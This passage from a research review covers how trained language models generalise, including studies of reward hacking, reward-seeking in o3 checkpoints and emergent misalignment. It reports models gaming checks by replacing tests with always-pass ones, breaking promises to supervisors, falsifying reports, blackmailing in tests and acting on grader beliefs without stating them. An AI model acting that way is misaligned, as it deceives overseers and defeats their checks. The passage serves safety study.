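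A vector added everywhere can't explain the results for cities and functions, because it would affect every name in the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained vectors that they added only at the code name. If such a vector makes the model treat "City 50337" much as it treats "Paris", the model can use everything it learned about Paris in pretraining. That would explain how it can answer questions about food after learning only distances.

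Finding a vector that fits thousands of distances still requires inference, which training carries out through small adjustments that reduce the error. Evans similarly says that some of the reasoning in such cases could be said to happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data. When someone later asks about the city, the model may only need to retrieve what it learned.

This might also explain why the code names worked better than Russ and Hay. The distance examples always use the code name as an input, so training changes how the network responds when it reads that name. Balesni and colleagues' models, by contrast, may have learned "Hay" mainly as an output.

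Wang and colleagues show that a vector is enough to produce these results, but not that ordinary fine-tuning always works this way. When they applied LoRA to all layers, the model failed almost completely on the questions about cities and functions, perhaps because it had fitted the training examples too closely. The trained vectors were also very unlike the obvious candidate, the difference between the network's states for the real name and the code name. Training on the same function again produced a different vector each time.

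Several results remain unexplained. The study didn't test the two unnamed functions, which have no code name where a vector could be added. It didn't test the fictional chatbots either. Adding one vector everywhere would make Aardvark answer in German too, so each chatbot would need its own vector. Even separate vectors wouldn't be enough when the prompt names only the maker, because the model would still have to connect Latent to Pangolin.

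Wang and colleagues tested models trained to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. Surprisingly, a vector added to every prompt reproduced this behaviour, apparently because it changed how the network attended to the trigger. Models in earlier work could report that they had a trigger, but neither the vector nor LoRA gave the model this ability, so the experiment can't explain it.

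### Documents about reward hacking

Berglund and colleagues' film-review experiment described a fictional chatbot. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, January 2025) tested whether documents about a real model could change its behaviour. The researchers generated two large sets of documents, one describing a world in which Claude always reward hacks when it can, and the other a world in which it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking without showing examples of it.

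The researchers continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to reward hack, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with reported problems. The table shows results for two of the models. Reward-seeking reasoning means the model wrote about maximising its reward in notes it had been told were private.

| | Before the documents | After "Claude always reward hacks" | After "Claude never reward hacks" |
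|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, XL model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reward-seeking reasoning, XL model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reward-seeking reasoning, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The two sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so mentioning the subject can't explain why they had opposite effects on behaviour. The documents' claims about Claude must have mattered. However, the measure was loose, because some criteria, such as whether the model used pretentious language, could also apply to an honest response. The results also varied across the series. The documents in which Claude reward hacks had no such effect on one model, and those in which it never does didn't reduce reward hacking in the smallest model.

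A clearer form of cheating was much rarer. In a programming task, Haiku could replace the test that graded its code with one that always passed. After the pro-hacking documents and simple training in how to format answers, it tried this in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%. Without the documents, it tried in 0.02% of cases and never succeeded.

More realistic further training eliminated or nearly eliminated the test replacement, and greatly weakened the other effects. Some small increases in reward hacking remained, though some may not be real. In another experiment, the researchers first used further training to reduce reward-seeking reasoning to a low level in all the models, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded both honest solutions and reward hacks. Reward-seeking reasoning became much more common in models trained on the pro-hacking documents than in the others. So the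 documents could affect what a model learned later, even when its behaviour no longer showed their influence.

Hu and colleagues warn that they used an unusually large amount of text and put it all at the end of pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues addressed the second problem by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. About 1% of the training text was invented documents about AI systems that behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action for an AI assistant.

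The model trained without added documents chose the bad action 45% of the time. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised this to 51%, and documents about well-behaved ones reduced it to 9%. But the training text contained thousands of documents about situations like the one in each question, so the models could partly rely on those. On a second set of questions with no matching documents, the documents about good behaviour still reduced bad choices from 40% to 6%, while those about bad behaviour had no effect.

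The benefit persisted after the models were all given the same further training in being helpful and safe. When the prompt also asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without added documents. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs also did better than the model without added documents, so training on descriptions of bad behaviour doesn't reliably make a model behave badly, at least after further training.

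Anthropic now uses such documents in training Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, so the model wasn't copying a response to that situation. The researchers think the stories changed its expectations of how an AI behaves. That would be a broad shift in a concept, much like the shift towards risk, and wouldn't require the model to derive each action from a stated principle.

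### Traits that emerge after later training

Documents can also link two behaviours so that later training in one brings out the other. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on documents about fictional characters. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from keeping their friends. Training on the documents alone produced neither behaviour. After further fine-tuning only to explain science like a rubber duck, the models also began to discourage friendships.

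Across three characters and two models, the second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of responses. It never appeared in models that received the later fine-tuning but had not been trained on the documents. How often it appeared also depended on which behaviour the researchers trained. Another character is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. When the researchers trained an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, only 10% of responses expressed a wish to conquer humanity, and none did when they trained an interest in AI. The percentages are rough because the researchers asked only ten questions per behaviour and sampled ten answers to each.

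Models could also combine links from separate documents. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a new character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. No document mentioned both whisky and the rubber-duck style, yet models fine-tuned only on that style recommended whisky in 64% of responses. The equivalent figures for the other two characters were 71% and 100%.

This resembles a two-hop question, with discouraging friendships as the bridge, but the model may not have drawn any conclusion. If training strengthens one trait and each trait is associated with the next, association alone could produce the whisky recommendations. Researchers could test whether the recommendations depend on the bridge by removing the tendency to discourage friendships before the final fine-tuning. Hahm and colleagues found that removing a linked behaviour this way can stop it from emerging later,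 but developers first have to know that the link exists.

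## Predicting how learned goals carry over to new situations

Developers can train a model on only a small sample of the situations it will meet, so they have to predict how its trained behaviour will carry over to the rest. The right prediction depends on how the model produces that behaviour. If it relies on association, the behaviour should carry over to situations that resemble the training examples and weaken as the resemblance does. If the model combines an aim with its beliefs about the situation, changing one belief could change what it does, even when the prompt looks the same.

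"Aim" and "belief" are shorthand here. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes a model's motivations as high-level features between its input and the features that select each token, and does not claim that models feel desires.

Suppose reinforcement learning has rewarded a coding model for writing programs that pass a set of tests. The model then learns from new documents that the grader, the automated process that scores its work, no longer runs the tests and instead rewards short programs. The next coding task looks just like the ones in training.

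Suppose a model trained to write programs that pass tests is told that the grader now rewards shorter programs. If the model has only acquired a habit of making tests pass, it will keep doing that. If it aims for whatever the grader rewards, it will write a shorter program, even if that program fails a test. To do that, it has to combine its aim with the new fact about the grader, and no training example rewarded writing a shorter program that fails a test.

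A model that aims to give users working code will also keep making the tests pass, so this change of belief doesn't distinguish it from the habitual model. They would differ if both learned that this user wanted a rough sketch and didn't care about the tests, because only the model that aims to help the user would change its program.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when a trained system remains competent in a new situation but pursues an aim its designers didn't intend. In the standard example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train an agent on a video game that rewarded it for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

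During training, "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward on every level, so the reward didn't favor learning one over the other. The difference appeared only when the researchers moved the coin. The agent's mistake required no reasoning, because the right-hand end of the level was associated with reward, much as Scarlett Johansson's name is associated with the United States.

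The usual remedy is to train on more varied situations, including some in which the two aims lead to different actions. If the coin moves around, running to the right no longer earns the reward. But this may not work when the unintended aim is to please the grader. The grader rewards the agent for collecting the coin wherever the developers put it, so an agent that works out what the grader rewards will keep scoring well.

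### Teaching a model what its grader rewards

Models sometimes write explicitly about their graders. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model *reward-seeking* if it represents its grader internally and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which can come from a narrow habit. For example, a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped may do so without considering what the grader rewards.

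A model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it, so what it writes is an unreliable measure of reward-seeking. Researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research therefore changed the model's belief and measured how much its behaviour changed in response.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a model that chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. To give models a new belief about what the grader rewards, the researchers fine-tuned them on invented articles, memos and transcripts written as if the belief were true, using about 4,600 documents for each belief. They didn't state the belief in the prompt because a capable model might doubt it or recognise a test. The documents described what the grader rewards but didn't show models acting on it, so a model couldn't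 copy the behaviour from them. Hu and colleagues' documents about Claude, by contrast, described how Claude behaves.

The first version of the method failed. The researchers trained some models to please one known authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, then used documents to teach them what that authority or a different one preferred. The models changed their behaviour by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One model that aimed to please the leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that aims to help users might adopt the grader's favourite style because it assumes users like it too.

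The researchers solved this by setting two authorities against each other. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers a certain style and users prefer the opposite, and another copy on documents in which the preferences are reversed. They then compared how often each copy used the style:

Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

- f is the style and ¬f is its opposite, for example two ways of building a list in Python.
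- G is the grader and D is the competing authority, which may be users or the developer's leadership.
- R(G_f, D_¬f) is how often the model uses f after learning that the grader prefers f and the other authority prefers ¬f. The second R is the rate after learning the reverse.
- logit R is the natural logarithm of R/(1 − R), the odds of using the style.

A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. The logarithm makes changes near 0% or 100% comparable with changes in the middle. Going from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by nine, from 1 to 9, and so does going from 90% to about 98.8%, a rise of less than 9 points.

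To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On a set of short Python tasks, each model favoured the authority it had been trained to please. They also tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. The difference between the two copies' rates averaged 86 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

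### Later versions of o3

The main experiment used versions of o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so OpenAI did not release these versions.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions favored the grader's preferences over those of users and of OpenAI's leadership more strongly than the earlier versions did, though the size of the trend varied between evaluations. The researchers chose neutral matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither option was better code. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the average gap changed comparatively little.

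Another experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. The last column, calculated from these rates, shows how many times higher the odds were with the first set of documents.

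| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain the late version's 78-point difference. In a second test, the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The late version also responded more strongly than the early one to the grader's supposed preference in this test.

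The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so reading that the grader rewarded completion changed little. Reading that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise. A developer who saw only the second condition might think the model had become honest, when its honesty depended on what it had read about the grader.

In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because all the documents discussed honesty and so made it more prominent. That effect is closer to association than to reasoning, and it was larger than the effect of the grader's preference.

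### Why the gap suggests combination, and what else could cause it

Both copies of the model read about the same authorities and the same two options, but what they read differs in which authority prefers which option. A habit of using double quotation marks would affect both copies equally and largely cancel out. A large gap appears only if a model connects the grader with its supposed preference and that connection influences the model's work on a task that doesn't state the preference.

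This makes the experiment similar to a two-hop question in which the intermediate result is what the grader wants. However, o3 writes a chain of thought, and in the honesty test it often stated the reason for its choice there. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model combined the aim and the belief without writing out the reasoning.

A simpler mechanism, which doesn't require the model to aim to please anyone, might also produce the gap. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks could make the idea of a grader more active whenever the model writes code. If the documents have linked "grader" with for-loops, the model would then be more likely to write for-loops, much as "rubber duck" led to whisky in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. Later versions would have larger gaps because their training had associated coding with grading more strongly.

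This explanation works better for quotation marks than for honesty, where the model has to apply a general preference to a particular promise and a particular tool. A harder test could separate the two explanations. The documents could state, without giving examples, that the grader rewards programs whose line count is a multiple of seven. To satisfy the grader, the model would have to count its lines and adjust the program, so making the phrase "multiple of seven" more prominent wouldn't be enough.

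The later versions may instead have been better at learning from the documents or applying them. The comparisons between other authorities don't fully rule this out. If a model is about equally likely to follow users or the leadership, learning their preferences better will still leave a gap near zero. But if it has always been slightly more likely to follow the grader, better learning will increase that gap. The honesty test is some evidence against this explanation, because the documents clearly affected the early version too, though in much the same way whatever the grader's preferences were.

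Højmark and colleagues matched the two sets of documents for length and variety, but accept that some unnoticed difference could favour one authority. They also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, because a model might take graders into account when it writes code and ignore them in ordinary conversation.

The trend may not hold for every model. In the December 2026 LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji tried to replicate the experiment on published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have given it less reason or opportunity to represent a grader. One failed replication on a different model can't show which difference mattered, but it does show that this kind of training doesn't always lead to measurable reward-seeking.

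Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit them for reward, and that the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. Like the swap of Texas for California, this intervention shows that the representation affects behaviour, but it does not show whether the model uses the representation to pursue an aim or has a set of habits that the representation triggers.

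### Insecure code and broader misbehaviour

A change in behaviour can spread widely without any stepwise reasoning. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model also gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to code, which they called *emergent misalignment*. OpenAI describes a similar effect in models trained to cheat in realistic scenarios.

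Resemblance between prompts can't easily explain this, since a request for personal advice looks nothing like a programming task. One control experiment points instead to a resemblance in the assistant's apparent intent. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the fine-tuned model didn't become broadly misaligned. The examples still contained insecure code but no longer suggested that the assistant meant harm.

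According to the persona explanation, a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning makes some of them more likely. The effect resembles a calculation with Bayes' rule, although the network doesn't have to carry out that calculation explicitly. Suppose a model initially gives a 1% probability to a malicious character and 99% to a helpful one. A malicious character would secretly insert a flaw in 50% of programs, and a helpful one would make such a mistake in 1%. After one flawed program, the probability of the malicious character is

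(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

After two flawed programs, the probability is about 96%. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would be about equally likely to include it, so the probability stays near 1%. This is consistent with the control experiment.

The malicious character's other traits come with it and affect answers on every subject. Strengthening a shared internal feature is enough to cause this, without the model reasoning that it writes insecure code, must therefore be malicious, and should now give bad advice. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single added vector could teach a model to describe its own insecure code accurately, which makes this kind of mechanism more plausible, though they were studying self-description and not emergent misalignment.

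Good behaviour can spread in the same way. OpenAI reports that training models on beneficial behaviour also improved their behaviour in subjects not used in training, and that the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. Similarly, training on Anthropic's stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail, although the stories did not discuss it.

Breadth alone is therefore poor evidence that a model reasons from an aim. The persona and reward-seeking explanations can also both be true of the same model. Training might, by association, make the model more likely to take on a character that tries to please graders, and the model might then use its beliefs about the grader to determine what that character would do. Changing those beliefs would then change the action but not the aim.

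### How training makes a trait more common

These experiments show that unrewarded traits can spread, and a formula from evolutionary biology helps to explain how. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for reinforcement learning. If a trait is something an observer can score from the model's output, such as agreeing with the user, then one training step changes its average level by

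ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

- T is the average level of the trait over all the model's outputs.
- s is the amount of the trait in a particular output.
- ω is the output's probability after the training step divided by its probability before it.
- Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to be the ones that became more likely.

This is a form of the Price equation. Traits measured inside the network require a second term because the same output can score differently after the network changes.

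Suppose a model gives four answers with equal probability, and the first two agree with the user. A training step changes their probabilities from 25% each to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so the values of ω are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The covariance between ω and agreement is (1.6 + 1.2)/4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, which equals the rise in agreement from 50% to 70%. Agreement would rise by this much even if the training had rewarded only correct answers and the answers that agreed with the user happened to be correct more often.

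Soubki and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggestion from another person. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and the researchers varied how often the suggestion was right. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change.

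These models resemble the agent that ran to the right. Following the suggestion often led to the same rewarded answer as doing the arithmetic, and the models came to rely on the suggestion. Nothing indicates that they reasoned about the grader.

The formula is true by definition, so its match with the measurements is unsurprising. Calculating ω also requires the model's probabilities after the update, so the formula describes a change that has already happened. To predict how a trait will spread, researchers need to know in advance which outputs training will make more likely.

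### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, addresses the causes more directly by introducing Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

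Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates split evenly across environments, and each environment has its own trick for earning a high score. Each trick gets 100 chances to be reinforced if there are 10 environments, but only two if there are 500. Working out what the grader rewards could help in all 1,000 updates in both cases, so adding environments gives each trick fewer chances to be reinforced without reducing the chances for this general strategy.

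*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training is varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, which means that

D ≈ c × p⁻ᵏ

Here p is the initial probability of reward-seeking reasoning, D is the variety of training at which it begins to dominate, and c and k are positive constants. If k were 1, reward-seeking reasoning that was ten times rarer at the start would need ten times as much variety to become dominant.

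This could partly reverse the lesson of the coin example. More varied training makes a narrow habit less useful, but the aim that replaces it could be one the developers like even less, or it could be the one they want. Careful arithmetic works in many environments, and so does a real effort to do what the user intends. The argument therefore implies that varied training will favour broad strategies. Predicting which one it will favour requires knowing how likely each was at the start and where the grader rewards something other than the intended behaviour.

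Unintended aims other than reward could also benefit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that focusing on AIs that care about reward leaves out several related motivations that are at least as plausible and carry different risks. A test based on beliefs about graders might miss some of these motivations.

### What a model could do with a new fact

Models' failure to link Russ to his spouse's birthplace once seemed to limit how a model could use new knowledge to pursue a hidden goal. That limit is weakening, because newer models are much better at answering multi-hop questions without writing out their reasoning.

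Reading what a model writes is also an incomplete safeguard. In tests designed to detect reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. If both measurements are accurate, at least 7% of the transcripts contained such an action but no writing about the grader.

Observed behaviour seems likely to become a less reliable guide to how models will act in new situations as they get better at using what they know. This inference goes beyond the o3 experiment, which deliberately taught each belief through thousands of documents. But if a model acts on an aim, learning a single fact could change its behaviour in many situations at once. For example, a coding model might learn that its developer has stopped checking a certain kind of work. It would probably keep working carefully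 if it did so out of habit, but it might stop if it was careful only to please the grader, even though the tasks and instructions were the same.

A model may still be unable to act on a fact it has learned as narrowly as the one about Russ and Hay. Models are unlikely to learn about how companies train and monitor AI systems this narrowly, because people often write about it.

But a model's ability to reason doesn't show that a particular behaviour comes from reasoning. Claude Mythos Preview seems to have first repeated a familiar opinion about AES instead of looking for the faster attack it later found. Similarly, a model that could work out what its grader rewards might still write tests out of habit, or be honest because training strengthened an honest character. Higher scores on questions about rivers and chemical elements suggest that models are more capable of goal-directed behaviour,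 but they are little evidence of how often it occurs.

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses a definition that helps to keep the two apart. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that influences its actions, and its influence is how much the actions would have differed without it. By that standard, researchers would need to change the supposed aim or belief and see whether the behaviour changes, as they did when they replaced the bridge in a two-hop question.

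Even when a test of this kind shows that a model follows its grader, researchers still need to know what the model believes the grader rewards before they can predict its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point out that when no grader is present, the approval the model had been pursuing is undefined. Its behaviour would then depend on the other aims and habits it had learned, which the experiment doesn't measure.
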